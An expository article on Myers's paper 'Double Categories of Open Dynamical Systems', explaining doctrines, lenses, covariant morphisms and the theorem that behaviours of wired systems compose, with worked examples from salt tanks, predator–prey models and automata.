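# David Jaz Myers's paper "Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems"

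## What problem does the paper address, and what had Spivak, Vagner and Lerman already done?

A dynamical system is a mathematical model of something that changes. It has a space of states, which are the ways the thing could be, and a rule for how it changes in each state. For a pendulum, the states are pairs of an angle and a speed, and the rule is a differential equation. For a traffic light, the states are three colours, and the rule gives the next colour. The system is closed when the change depends only on the current state. An open dynamical system also accepts inputs from outside, which can alter how its state changes, and exposes an output that other systems can read.

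David Jaz Myers's *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* gives a single definition of open dynamical system that covers automata, Markov decision processes (models in which an agent's actions affect the probabilities of what happens next) and differential equations with parameters. Myers, then at Johns Hopkins University, posted the paper on 12 May 2020 and submitted it to ACT2020, that year's applied category theory conference. It appeared in 2021 in *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*, volume 333, pages 154–167.

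Models of closed systems have worked well in sciences that can isolate what they study, but a cell dies when it is cut off from everything outside its walls. Myers wants a theory of open systems like the cell. It should let us wire small systems together into a bigger one, feeding the outputs of some into the inputs of others. It should also let us compare systems, using maps from the states of one to the states of another that are compatible with the dynamics, meaning that running the first system and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then running the second system.

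Comparing systems is useful in practice because much of what people want to know about a system is a map of this sort. An equilibrium is a map into the system from a single motionless point. A periodic orbit is a map from a circle that turns at constant speed, and a solution of a differential equation is a map from an interval of time on which a clock runs forward. The difficulty is to compose systems and compare them in one framework, so that we can work out the maps into the whole from the maps into each part.

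### Categories, functors and double categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end compose into one, the way a longer chain is grouped doesn't affect its composite, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, and so do closed dynamical systems and the maps just described. A functor from one category to another sends objects to objects, arrows to arrows, and composites to the composites of the images. Functors are useful in this subject largely because they preserve composition. Suppose each pattern for assembling parts is an arrow, and a functor turns each pattern into an operation on differential equations. Then assembling a machine in two stages gives the same equations as assembling it in one.

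Wiring and comparing are hard to fit in a single category because they are different kinds of arrow between roughly the same objects. A double category can hold both, because it has horizontal and vertical arrows between its objects, and arrows compose only with others of the same kind. It also has squares, with horizontal arrows along the top and bottom and vertical arrows down the sides. Each square represents the compatibility of its four arrows. Squares can be pasted together sideways and downwards, so local compatibilities combine into larger ones.

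### Two salt tanks

The wiring job already had a thorough treatment for differential equations. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, which reached its journal in 2015, define an open system as a pair of smooth maps:

f_in : M × U_in → TM

f_out : M → U_out

Here M is the space of states, U_in the space of inputs and U_out the space of outputs. All three are manifolds, meaning spaces that look like ordinary n-dimensional space close up. TM, the tangent bundle of M, consists of all pairs of a state and a velocity at that state. The map f_in takes a state and an input and returns a velocity at that same state, while f_out returns an output that depends only on the state. If the input and output spaces are each a single point, the system is just a vector field on M, which is a closed system.

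Vagner and colleagues keep the pattern of connection separate from the equations. A box, in their sense, is an empty shell with input ports and output ports, each labelled with the manifold of values it can carry. A wiring diagram places a box X inside a box Y and fixes where values come from. Each input of X reads from an output of X or from an input of Y, and each output of Y reads from an output of X. The matching is one-to-one, so wires never split and no port dangles. Nor may a wire run straight across Y from input to output, because composing such diagrams could create a closed loop of wire. Several boxes side by side count as one box with all their ports. (The operad of the title is the bookkeeping for this: an operad describes operations that take several things in and give one thing out.)

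Their running example is a textbook exercise from Boyce and DiPrima. Tank 1 holds 30 gallons of water containing Q₁ ounces of salt, and tank 2 holds 20 gallons containing Q₂ ounces. From outside, tank 1 receives 1.5 gallons a minute of brine with 1 ounce of salt per gallon, and tank 2 receives 1 gallon a minute with 3 ounces per gallon. Tank 1 pumps 3 gallons a minute into tank 2. Tank 2 pumps 1.5 gallons a minute back and drains another 2.5 out of the system. Each tank takes in as much liquid as it loses, so only the amount of salt varies.

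Consider each tank alone. Tank 1 loses 3/30 of its salt every minute and gains whatever arrives through its two inlets, at rates a₁ and b₁:

Q₁′ = −0.1 Q₁ + a₁ + b₁, with output 0.1 Q₁

Tank 2 loses 4/20 of its salt every minute, and its outflow goes through two pipes:

Q₂′ = −0.2 Q₂ + a₂ + b₂, with outputs 0.075 Q₂ (back to tank 1) and 0.125 Q₂ (to the drain)

Neither description mentions the other tank. That information is in the diagram, which sets b₁ = 0.075 Q₂ and b₂ = 0.1 Q₁. The outside supply gives a₁ = 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and a₂ = 1 × 3 = 3. Substitution produces the textbook's equations:

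Q₁′ = 1.5 − 0.1 Q₁ + 0.075 Q₂

Q₂′ = 3 + 0.1 Q₁ − 0.2 Q₂

A student would write these down at once, using the plumbing without noticing. Vagner and colleagues call this a "hidden step", and their construction performs it for any diagram. When the combined system is in state s and receives outer input y, its velocity is f_in(s, φ_in(f_out(s), y)), where φ_in is the part of the diagram that supplies the inner inputs. This isn't circular because the readout depends only on the state, so the outputs can be computed first, then the inputs, then the velocities.

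They prove that this assignment is a functor that also respects placing boxes side by side. Wiring together any finite number of systems of differential equations, by any diagram, therefore gives another open system of the same kind, which can go inside a larger box. The order in which the boxes are nested does not affect the equations.

This leaves out comparisons between systems, which the tanks also illustrate. Setting both rates to zero and adding the equations gives 4.5 = 0.125 Q₂, so the salt settles at Q₂ = 36 and Q₁ = 42 ounces. That equilibrium is one such comparison, given by a map from a one-point system into the wired pair.

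Vagner and colleagues define maps between open systems. Such a map is a triple of smooth maps, one each for states, inputs and outputs, that respects both f_in and f_out. These maps form a category, and they use its products to set systems side by side before wiring them. But their wiring functor assigns to each box only a set of open systems, without the maps between them, and they prove nothing about what wiring does to those maps.

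### Both kinds of arrow at once

Lerman and Spivak take up that question in *An Algebra of Open Continuous Time Dynamical Systems and Networks* (2016). They observe that the two jobs call for "roughly the same objects but completely different morphisms" (a morphism is an arrow in a category), and a condition relating the two kinds of morphism. A double category provides this structure.

Lerman and Spivak define open systems a little differently from the 2014 paper. They start with a surjective submersion p : Q → M, a smooth map onto M whose derivative is also onto at every point. M is the space of states, and a point of Q is a state together with an input. An open system is then a smooth map F from Q to TM that sends each point q to a velocity at the state p(q). When Q is a product M × U, this is the familiar case of a differential equation with parameters in U. They don't assume a product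 because many systems have no natural way to split their variables into states and inputs, a point they take from the control theorist Jan Willems. They also drop the separate output space and treat the entire state as visible.

They compare two open systems using a dynamical morphism, which is a map of submersions that carries the first system's velocities to the second's. They wire systems using an interconnection map, which is a map of submersions that is smoothly invertible on states, so that in effect only the inputs change. For example, given an open system F(m, u, v) and a function φ from states to values of v, plugging in φ gives the system G(m, u) = F(m, u, φ(m)).

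The double category has submersions as its objects, maps of submersions as its horizontal arrows, interconnection maps as its vertical arrows and commuting squares as its squares. A functor sends each submersion to the vector space of all open systems on it. An interconnection map becomes a linear map between these vector spaces, since substitution preserves sums and scalar multiples. A map of submersions f becomes a linear relation, the set of all pairs of systems that f relates. It doesn't become a linear map because f generally doesn't carry a vector field on one space to a vector field on the other. Two states that f sends to the same point may have different velocities, and points that f doesn't reach get no velocity.

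This functor is lax, which means that it preserves composition only up to a one-way comparison. Systems related in two steps are also related in one, but the converse can fail. In Lerman and Spivak's example, a line lies in a plane inside three-dimensional space, and the system on the line is motion at unit speed. A vector field on the space agrees with this motion on the line but points out of the plane elsewhere in the plane. The inclusion of the line in the space relates these two systems, but no vector field on the plane is related to both by the intermediate inclusions, because no field on the plane can match velocities that leave it.

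They prove in their main theorem (Theorem 4.16) that if maps relate the component systems of one network to those of another, and these maps are compatible with the two wiring patterns, then the wired-up systems are related as well. Determining whether maps exist between dynamical systems is hard in general, so it is useful to be able to look for them one component at a time.

A network of three identical cells shows how this works. Let w(x, u) be the velocity of a cell in state x that receives input u, where inputs are themselves states of other cells. Cell 1 reads from cell 2, cell 2 reads from cell 1, and cell 3 reads from cell 2:

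(x₁, x₂, x₃)′ = (w(x₁, x₂), w(x₂, x₁), w(x₃, x₂))

The second network is a single cell that takes its own state as input, so x′ = w(x, x). The diagonal map from this network to the first sends x to (x, x, x). The theorem applies if one square commutes. Along one path, the diagonal sends x to (x, x, x), which the three-cell wiring turns into three copies of the pair (x, x). Along the other, the one-cell wiring turns x into (x, x), and copying gives the same three pairs. The square therefore commutes, so for every choice of w the diagonal carries the one-cell dynamics into the three-cell dynamics. This means that cells that start equal stay equal, and each follows x′ = w(x, x).

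For instance, if w(x, u) = u − x³ on the real line, the single cell obeys x′ = x − x³, which has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The network must then have equilibria at (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). It may also have equilibria off the diagonal, but this map gives no information about them.

Lerman and Spivak concede that anyone can verify the three-cell case by hand. It is also close to known results on synchrony in coupled cell networks, which Martin Golubitsky, Ian Stewart and their collaborators had studied. A less expected example uses two cells on the real line and component maps that square a variable. Here the theorem gives a family of systems in which the parabola x₁ = x₂² is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts on the curve stays on it. The coupled cell formalism cannot produce such a curve, so the theorem goes beyond the earlier work.

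### An upgrade proposed in 2016

Lerman and Spivak end by comparing their construction with the wiring diagrams of 2014. They call the earlier functor "a bit coarse" because it records only a set of systems for each box. Assigning a category instead would keep the maps between systems. One could then make the wiring diagrams into a double category and extend the functor to match. They say they may address this elsewhere.

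Lerman's *Networks of Open Systems* (2017) did not do so. Lerman explains that the work began as a joint project with Spivak and cites the 2016 paper as an earlier version. The new version defines a network as a finite list of submersions with an interconnection map, defines a map between networks, and proves that such a map relates the resulting systems. The data in the definition of a map between networks are the same as the hypotheses of the 2016 theorem, so the advance is more in naming and interpreting them than in proving a stronger result.

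In the 2017 text, Lerman credits Paulo Tabuada and George Pappas with the category of open systems (in the form without separate outputs), whereas the 2014 paper had said that its authors knew of no earlier definition. The 2017 text also corrects the equation of the parabola, which the 2016 text prints with the two variables exchanged. In the comparison with wiring diagrams, it changes "a bit coarse" to "very coarse" and drops the proposal to upgrade them.

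Myers's construction has the same structure as that proposal. It assigns a category of systems to each interface, which consists of the outputs a system exposes and the inputs it accepts at each output. The interfaces form a double category, with one kind of arrow for wiring systems together and another for comparing them. The interface hides a system's states, as in the 2014 paper, whereas the 2016 paper makes them part of the objects. Myers's definition of an open system also includes both older definitions as special cases. The 2014 definition covers differential equations in which the same inputs are available at every output, and the 2016 definition is essentially the case in which a system exposes its whole state.

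The papers also differ considerably. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman work with differential equations throughout, while Myers treats these as one choice among several. For wiring, Myers uses lenses, which are pairs of maps that send outputs forward and inputs back. Lenses can compute with the values they carry, as can the interconnection maps in the 2016 paper, but the wires in the 2014 paper can only pass values on. The 2016 paper already contains the idea that a trajectory is a map out of a simple system, but it has no general theorem for computing all such behaviours of a composite from those of its parts. For this, Myers builds on Spivak's 2015 paper on steady states.

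None of this shows that one paper led to the other. Myers lists nine references, five of them by Spivak alone or with co-authors, and thanks Spivak for conversation and comments during drafting. Neither the 2014 paper nor the 2016 paper is on the list.

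## How does the paper define a system and the two kinds of map between systems?

Myers gives one definition of a system that covers automata, which jump from one state to the next, Markov decision processes, which jump at random, and differential equations, whose state changes continuously. The definition can cover all three because it leaves open what counts as a possible change. Anyone using it has to choose this first, and Myers calls the choice a doctrine.

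### Doctrines

Definition 1.1 of the paper begins with a category C whose objects serve as spaces, such as sets with functions between them, or Euclidean spaces ℝⁿ with smooth functions. Each space B also has a category Bun(B) of bundles over it. A bundle E over B is a family of spaces, one fibre E_b for each point b of B. Inputs form a bundle because the inputs a system accepts may depend on its current output. For example, a cash machine accepts a PIN on one screen and an amount of money on another.

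A map f : A → B turns each bundle E over B into a bundle f*E over A, called the pullback, whose fibre at a is the fibre of E at f(a). For example, if f sends each internal state of the cash machine to the screen it shows, then f* converts a list of inputs for each screen into a list of inputs for each state. Pullback also acts on maps between bundles and respects composition, so Bun is an arrow-reversing functor from C to the category of categories. Category theorists call such a functor an indexed category.

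The last ingredient, T, assigns to each space S a bundle TS over S, whose fibre at s contains the changes possible in state s. It also assigns to each map φ : S → S′ a map Tφ, which carries changes at s to changes at φ(s). Myers defines T using the Grothendieck construction ∫Bun, a category whose objects are the bundles over all spaces. An arrow from (E, B) to (E′, B′), called a bundle map here, consists of a map g : B → B′ and, for each b in B, a map g♯ from the fibre of E at b to the fibre of E′ at g(b). T is a functor from C to ∫Bun, and it is called a section because it sends each space S to a bundle over S itself.

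An open dynamical system in the doctrine (Bun, T) has a space S of states, an interface (I, O) with the inputs I forming a bundle over the outputs O, and two maps:

r : S → O

u : r*I → TS

In state s, the system exposes the output r(s) and accepts an input i from the fibre of I at r(s). The update u(s, i) is one of the changes possible at s.

For deterministic automata, the spaces are sets. A bundle over S is a single set X, which is the fibre at every point of S, and a map from X to Y over S is a function S × X → Y. An automaton can jump from any state to any other, so the fibre of TS at every state is S. The update is therefore the usual function u : S × I → S.

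Myers's slides for a June 2020 talk, *Double Categories of Dynamical Systems*, replace the functions S × X → Y with functions S × X → MY, where M is a strong monad. A monad is a uniform way to replace definite outcomes with indefinite ones, and "strong" means that a definite value can be carried alongside an indefinite one. If MY is the set D(Y) of probability distributions on Y, the update assigns a distribution over next states to each state and action, so the system is a Markov decision process. Using distributions on pairs of a real number and a state adds a reward to each transition. The readout is still an ordinary function, so only the update is random.

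For differential equations, the spaces are Euclidean and the fibre of TS at s is the space of velocities at s. The update is a smooth function u : ℝⁿ × ℝᵏ → ℝⁿ, and the equation is s′ = u(s, i). T sends a map to its derivative, and it preserves composition by the chain rule. If the spaces are manifolds and the bundles are submersions, the available inputs can vary from point to point, as Lerman and Spivak wanted.

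The slides also define maps between doctrines, which convert systems of one kind into systems of another. For example, every deterministic automaton becomes a stochastic one whose next state has probability 1. Euler's method also converts systems, but it is not quite a map between doctrines because it only approximately preserves the maps between systems. It turns the differential equation s′ = u(s, i) into an automaton that jumps from s to s + εu(s, i), for a small step ε. Suppose φ is a map between state spaces, with derivative Dφ at s, and v is a velocity at s. Jumping and then applying φ leads to φ(s + εv), while applying φ and then jumping leads to φ(s) + εDφ(v). These agree only up to an error of order ε².

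### Wiring with lenses

A lens, in its older form, is a pair of functions that programmers use to read and update part of a data structure. The function get might read the postcode in a customer's record, while put takes the record and a new postcode and returns the updated record. An automaton has the same shape, with the readout S → O as get and the update S × I → S as put.

Differential equations don't fit this pattern, since put would return a velocity and the older definition doesn't require it to be a velocity at the current state. Spivak (2019), in *Generalized Lens Categories via Functors C^op → Cat*, fixed this by defining a category of lenses for every indexed category, partly to include open continuous systems. Here, a lens from (I, O) to (I′, O′) consists of a map w : O → O′ and a map w♯ : w*I′ → I. For each output o, w♯ turns an input accepted at w(o) into an input accepted at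 o. A bundle map differs only in the direction of its second part.

With these definitions, an open dynamical system is a lens from (TS, S) to (I, O), with forward part r and backward part u. Topos Institute's *Symbolic presentations of dynamical systems* (2023) suggests thinking of (TS, S) as the interface whose output is the state and whose input is the direction in which to move. The lens replaces this total access with the outputs and inputs the system actually has.

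Wiring is now composition. Following a system (u, r) with a lens (w, w♯) gives a new system with the same states. Its output is w(r(s)), and its response to an outer input i′ is

u(s, w♯(r(s), i′))

This has the same form as the formula Vagner and colleagues used for their wiring diagrams. Lens composition is associative, so the order of assembly again makes no difference. Myers calls this way of changing a system a contravariant morphism.

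The paper's example is a population of rabbits R and one of foxes F. Taken separately, they follow the equations

R′ = αR − βR

F′ = γF − δF

where α and γ are birth rates and β and δ are death rates. Each system exposes its population and accepts its two rates as inputs. Side by side they make one system with states (R, F), outputs (R, F) and four inputs. Foxes eat rabbits, so the rabbits' death rate should grow with the number of foxes and the foxes' birth rate with the number of rabbits:

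β = cF, γ = dR

A lens expresses this. Forwards it leaves (R, F) alone. Backwards it takes the populations and the two remaining inputs, α and δ, and supplies all four rates:

((R, F), (α, δ)) ↦ (α, cF, dR, δ)

Composing gives the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey:

R′ = αR − cFR

F′ = dRF − δF

The constants c and d appear in the lens but in neither of the original systems, so the lens contains all the model's assumptions about how the species interact.

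### Comparing systems

A covariant morphism from one system to another has a map of states φ : S → S′ and a bundle map (g, g♯) from the first interface to the second. For automata it must satisfy two equations, for every state s and every input i accepted there:

r′(φ(s)) = g(r(s))

u′(φ(s), g♯(r(s), i)) = φ(u(s, i))

The first matches the outputs. The second is the usual compatibility with the dynamics, except that g♯ translates the input as well.

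For example, a counter might have states 0, 1, 2 and 3, expose its state, add its input of 0 or 1, and go from 3 back to 0. Sending each number to its parity is a covariant morphism to a two-state counter, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its terms. Recording only whether the count is zero doesn't define a covariant morphism, because 1 and 3 would both become "not zero", but adding 1 takes 1 to 2 and 3 to 0.

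For differential equations, the right-hand side of the second condition becomes the derivative of φ applied to the velocity u(s, i). This determines which morphisms are trajectories, steady states and periodic orbits.

Take the system ds/dt = 1 on the real line, a clock whose output is the time. A covariant morphism from it to a system (u, r) is a path x(t) through the states together with an input signal i(t), such that

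x′(t) = u(x(t), i(t))

A morphism from a clock to another system is a trajectory of that system. The clock has to expose the time because g and g♯ can depend only on exposed outputs. If the clock did not expose the time, each morphism could supply only one constant input, and the target's output would also have to stay constant. Some solutions don't exist for all time, such as the solution of x′ = x² that starts at 1, which becomes infinite at t = 1. These need a clock that runs on an interval. For automata, the clock counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a morphism is a sequence of states with sₙ₊₁ = u(sₙ, iₙ).

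A morphism from a system with a single state picks out a state s and an input i accepted there. For an automaton, the morphism condition becomes u(s, i) = s, so the system stays in state s when given input i. For a differential equation, it becomes u(s, i) = 0, because the only velocity at a single point is zero and derivatives send zero to zero. In both cases, s is a steady state for the input i. In the rabbit and fox model with α = 1, c = 0.1, d = 0.02 and δ = 0.5, one such morphism picks out the state with 25 rabbits and 10 foxes, and another picks out the state with no animals.

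A periodic orbit is a morphism from an automaton that steps around a cycle of n states. The morphism is a list of n states and n inputs in which each state and its input lead to the next state, and the last pair leads back to the first state. The true period may be less than n, since a steady state repeated n times also qualifies. For differential equations on manifolds, a circle traversed at constant speed replaces the cycle.

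A morphism from the counting clock to a Markov decision process has to match a deterministic step with a random one, and the equation holds only where the next state has probability 1. This excludes most of the paths a random system can take. For machines with several allowed next states, *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Capucci, 2025) relaxes the equation, requiring only that the transitions out of φ(s) include the images of those out of s. A path of allowed steps then counts as a morphism from the clock. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) took up the open question of whether stochastic and non-deterministic theories have suitable clocks in general.

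### The double category of interfaces

Lenses and bundle maps have the same objects, so they can be the two kinds of arrow in a double category. Myers makes lenses vertical and bundle maps horizontal. Consider a square with a bundle map h along the top, a bundle map g along the bottom, a lens w down the left side and a lens v down the right. Capucci writes out the conditions for it element by element. In the present letters, for every output o at the top left and every input i accepted at w(o), they are

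g(w(o)) = v(h(o))

h♯(o, w♯(o, i)) = v♯(h(o), g♯(w(o), i))

Outputs travel from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right, and inputs from the bottom left to the top right. Each has two routes, which must agree. A square has no data beyond its sides, so four given sides bound at most one square. If the top side is Tφ and the vertical sides are two systems, these two conditions are exactly the equations for a covariant morphism.

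Myers calls this way of producing a double category from an indexed category the Grothendieck double construction. The double category's horizontal arrows come from ∫Bun, the ordinary Grothendieck construction of Bun. Its vertical arrows come from applying the ordinary construction after reversing the maps within each Bun(B).

Proposition 4.2 of the paper describes the result in another way, and the proof is in a companion paper, Myers's *Cartesian Factorization Systems and Grothendieck Fibrations* (2020). Every lens from (I, O) to (I′, O′) splits into two bundle maps that start from a common middle object:

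(I, O) ← (w*I′, O) → (I′, O′)

The left-hand map changes only the inputs, while the right-hand map changes the outputs and carries each fibre over intact. A pair of maps out of a common object is a span, and by the proposition, the double category of interfaces is equivalent to a double category of spans of this form. As a corollary, any functor out of ∫Bun that preserves pullbacks extends to a double functor from interfaces to spans, which is useful for the paper's main theorem on behaviours. Most of the companion paper is expository. After Myers posted a first draft, several mathematicians pointed out earlier versions of its results, and in the revised text he claims novelty only for the Grothendieck double construction and the final theorem, that the construction is functorial.

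### All open systems together

Myers sorts systems by interface. Dyn(I, O) is the category of systems with interface (I, O), and its arrows are the covariant morphisms that leave the interface unchanged. A lens from (I, O) to (I′, O′) gives a functor from Dyn(I, O) to Dyn(I′, O′) that rewires every system and every map between systems.

A bundle map assigns to each pair of systems, one on each interface, the set of covariant morphisms between them that lie over that map, but it gives no such recipe for turning one system into another. This part of Dyn is lax, like Lerman and Spivak's functor, because a morphism over a composite of two bundle maps need not split into a morphism over each. The paper calls a family of this kind an indexed double category. The later name is *doubly indexed category*, which nLab traces to Myers's book on categorical systems theory.

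In the July 2020 slides, also titled *Double Categories of Dynamical Systems*, Myers explains that keeping the interfaces separate lets one choose the parameters first and then get the set of trajectories for that choice. A bundle map out of the clock's interface is a choice of input signal and output signal, and Dyn returns the trajectories that fit it. For the system x′ = i − x with x hidden, each input signal has one trajectory for every starting value. If the system exposes x, the output signal fixes the path, so at most one trajectory fits.

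Myers puts all the systems in one structure by applying a double Grothendieck construction to Dyn, which is indexed by the double category of interfaces. The result is the double category of open dynamical systems, whose horizontal arrows are covariant morphisms and whose vertical arrows rewire systems along lenses. This construction differs from the similarly named Grothendieck double construction, used earlier to produce the double category of interfaces from categories of bundles.

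A change of units shows what the squares add. Suppose one team counts rabbits singly and another counts them in thousands. Dividing R by 1,000 is a covariant morphism from the first team's rabbit system to the second's, with the birth and death rates unchanged, because R′ = αR − βR keeps its form under rescaling. The foxes need no conversion. Each team then wires the species together with its own constants, the first using c and d and the second using c₁ and d₁. To check the square of interfaces, compare the rates that the two lenses supply:

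(α, cF, dR, δ) and (α, c₁F, d₁R/1000, δ)

They agree for all populations exactly when c₁ = c and d₁ = 1000d, so if d = 0.02, the second team needs d₁ = 20. Pasting this square below the morphism between the parts then gives a morphism between the two Lotka–Volterra systems, so we don't have to check the combined differential equations. This morphism carries the first team's steady state of 25 rabbits and 10 foxes to 0.025 thousand rabbits and 10 foxes. With two separate categories, one for wiring and one for comparing, we could still describe both lenses and the change of units, but nothing would connect them, and we would have to check the combined equations for every pair of models.

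## In what sense do the behaviours of a whole follow from those of its parts?

A behaviour is a covariant morphism out of a fixed simple system, and the simplest behaviours are steady states. Spivak (2016), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, gives each automaton a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. The entry for input a and output b is the number of states that output b and don't change on input a. If one automaton feeds its output into another, the matrix of the pair is the product of their matrices.

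In Spivak's example, a colour machine accepts T or F and outputs a colour:

| State | Output | Next state on T | Next state on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Red | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Green | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Blue | 1 | 4 |

It feeds a direction machine, which accepts a colour and outputs Up or Down:

| State | Output | Next state on Red | Next state on Blue | Next state on Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
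| p | Up | p | p | q |
| q | Down | p | r | q |
| r | Up | q | r | p |

On T, the colour machine stays put only in state 2, which outputs Red. On F, it stays put in states 1 and 4, which both output Blue. With columns in the order Red, Blue, Green, its matrix has rows (1 0 0) for T and (0 2 0) for F. The direction machine's matrix, with columns Up and Down, has rows (1 0) for Red, (2 0) for Blue and (0 1) for Green. Their product has two rows:

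T: (1 0)

F: (4 0)

The pair has twelve states, of which five are steady: (2, p) on T, and (1, p), (1, r), (4, p) and (4, r) on F. All five output Up. (Spivak's comment on the product assigns Down to four of them, which is a slip. A later example in the same paper lists the five states and agrees with the tables.)

The product works because a pair of states is steady exactly when the colour machine stays put on the outer input and the direction machine stays put on the colour it receives. For a fixed colour, these conditions are independent, so we multiply the two counts. Each state of the colour machine outputs only one colour, so adding these products over all the colours counts no pair twice.

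Other wirings have their own matrix operations. Placing systems side by side gives the Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. Feedback gives a partial trace, which keeps the entries where the output that goes back equals the input it supplies, and adds them up. One formula covers all these cases. If M is the matrix of the parts side by side and the wiring is a lens (w, w♯), the entry of the new matrix for outer input i′ and outer output o′ is

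N(i′, o′) = the sum of M(w♯(o, i′), o) over all inner outputs o with w(o) = o′

Spivak also works through a chain of eight machines in which the last sends one of its outputs back to the first. Together they have 5,832 states. The six in the middle are identical. Each has a matrix with rows (1 1) and (0 1), whose sixth power has rows (1 6) and (0 1). Multiplying this power by the matrices at the two ends and taking the partial trace gives 16 steady states on T and 2 on F, without writing out the table of all 5,832 states.

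### Spans as matrices of sets

We can't identify the steady states from their counts, and counts are little use for trajectories because there are usually infinitely many. Spivak therefore gives a second version in which each entry is the set of steady states itself. Forming pairs replaces multiplication, and disjoint union replaces addition. The entry for F and Up becomes the set of pairs with one member from {1, 4} and one from {p, r}, which has the same four elements as before.

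We can read a span from V to W, here a set X with maps to both, as a matrix of sets by letting the entry X(v, w) be the set of elements of X that go to v and to w. To compose it with a span Y from W to U, we take all pairs (x, y) whose members go to the same element of W. The entry of the composite at (v, u) is then

the disjoint union, over all w in W, of X(v, w) × Y(w, u)

This is matrix multiplication for sets, and it still makes sense when V and W are infinite, for instance when their elements are signals that vary over time.

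Patrick Schultz, Spivak and Christina Vasilakopoulou had already treated spans as a type of system in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (2016), where a wiring diagram acts on a span by composing it with other spans. Myers instead specifies a system by an update and a readout, and uses spans to describe its behaviours.

### The main theorem

Theorem 6.2 of *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems* extends Spivak's result from steady states to any behaviour whose representing system C exposes its entire state. For each interface J, let B(J) be the set of bundle maps from C's interface to J. If C is a clock, an element of B(J) is an output signal together with an input signal. If C has a single state, an element is one output together with one input accepted at that output.

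Each system with interface J has a set of behaviours, each with its signals in B(J). A lens from J to K gives a span from B(J) to B(K), whose elements are the pairs of signals, one at J and one at K, that fit the wiring. By the theorem, a behaviour of the rewired system amounts to a behaviour of the original system together with an element of the span that has the same signals at J.

In the July 2020 slides, Myers describes this as multiplying a vector by a matrix. Each entry of the vector is the set of behaviours with a particular choice of signals at J, and the matrix comes from the wiring. Spivak uses matrices to represent the machines themselves, but gets the same answers. Side by side, the colour and direction machines have 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 choices of inputs and outputs, while the composite has 2 × 2 = 4. The wiring matrix has a 1 wherever the direction machine's input equals the colour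 machine's output and the remaining signals match the outer ones. For F and Up, the multiplication adds one entry of the vector for each colour: 0 × 1 for Red, 2 × 2 for Blue and 0 × 0 for Green, which makes 4.

The same machines illustrate what the theorem adds. Take C to be a cycle of four states that exposes its position, and apply the inputs T, F, T, T over and over. The colour machine can go round 1, 2, 3, 4, with outputs Blue, Red, Green, Blue, and this is its only orbit of four steps that starts in time with those inputs. The direction machine, driven by that sequence of colours, returns to its starting state after four steps only if it starts in r, when it passes through r, r, q, q. Multiplying the two entries gives exactly one orbit of the pair:

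(1, r) → (2, r) → (3, q) → (4, q) → (1, r)

The orbit's outputs are Up, Up, Down, Down. Of its four states, only (1, r) is ever steady, and only when the input is F. In the orbit, the input at that state is T, so the system moves on. The orbit therefore can't be found from tables of steady states.

The result generalises Theorem 4.40 of Spivak's paper, which proves it for sets of steady states. It allows other behaviours, and it holds in any doctrine and for lenses that compute with the values they carry. It also covers maps between systems. A covariant morphism from one system to another sends behaviours of the first to behaviours of the second by composition, and the result is the same whether we do this before or after wiring. Lynch and colleagues point out that a behaviour functor for open systems has to satisfy many conditions, which are much easier to check when the functor is defined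 as the morphisms out of a fixed system.

### Why the representing system must expose its entire state

Suppose we have a behaviour of the rewired system. It consists of a map φ from the states of C to the states of the system, together with signals at the outer interface K. To get back to a behaviour of the original system, we need the signals at the inner interface J. The output signal there is a function g on the outputs of C, and for every state c it must satisfy

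g(r_C(c)) = r(φ(c))

where r_C and r are the two readouts. If C exposes its entire state, r_C(c) is just c, so g(c) = r(φ(c)) is the only possibility. The lens then works out the inner input from this output and the outer input. Every behaviour of the whole therefore comes from exactly one behaviour of the parts with matching signals.

The condition applies only to C, and the systems we study can hide any amount of their state. The usual representing systems satisfy the condition, since the clock outputs the time, the cycle outputs its position, and the one-state system's only state is known without any output.

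A small example, worked out from the definitions, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let C be a system that cycles between two states and has only one input and one output, so it exposes nothing about its state. Let the other system be a toggle that switches between off and on at every step and outputs its state. A morphism from C to the toggle must send C's single output to either off or on, so it must send both states of C to the same state of the toggle. But C and the toggle both change state at every step, so the morphism must also send the two states of C to different states, which means no such morphism exists.

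If we now wire the toggle into a box that discards its output, the constraint on outputs disappears and there are two morphisms, one sending the first state of C to off and the other sending it to on. The whole has two behaviours while its only part has none, so no multiplication could have produced them. If C exposes its state, there are two morphisms both before and after we discard the output.

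The opposite failure occurs when C has an output that it never produces. Two morphisms can then differ only in where they send this output, so discarding the outputs merges behaviours that were previously distinct.

Capucci shows how far the hypothesis can be relaxed: for systems of the form Myers defines, the behaviours of a whole are always exactly those computed from its parts if and only if the representing system C has an invertible readout. Such a readout can relabel the states of C but cannot hide any. If the readout is not invertible, there is still a map from matched behaviours of the parts to behaviours of the whole, but it can miss some behaviours of the whole, as with the toggle, or merge different matched behaviours, as with the spare output.

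Myers's paper, an extended abstract, constructs the functor in Theorem 6.2 but does not separately prove that it has the required properties. Capucci credits the "if" half of the criterion to Theorem 5.3.3.1 of Myers's 2021 book. The main step is the short argument above that recovers the inner signals, which a reader can check line by line for automata.

### Solving first and substituting later

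For differential equations, the theorem means that two ways of working give the same solutions. We can substitute the exposed variables into the parameters and solve the combined equations, or we can solve each system with its parameters left free and substitute afterwards. Take the systems

x′ = −x

y′ = i − y

and plug x into i. Solving first gives x = ae^(−t) for some constant a. For any input signal i, it also gives

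y(t) = e^(−t) (b + ∫₀ᵗ e^s i(s) ds)

for some constant b. Substituting x for i turns the integral into at, so y = (b + at)e^(−t). Solving x′ = −x and y′ = x − y together gives the same pair of functions.

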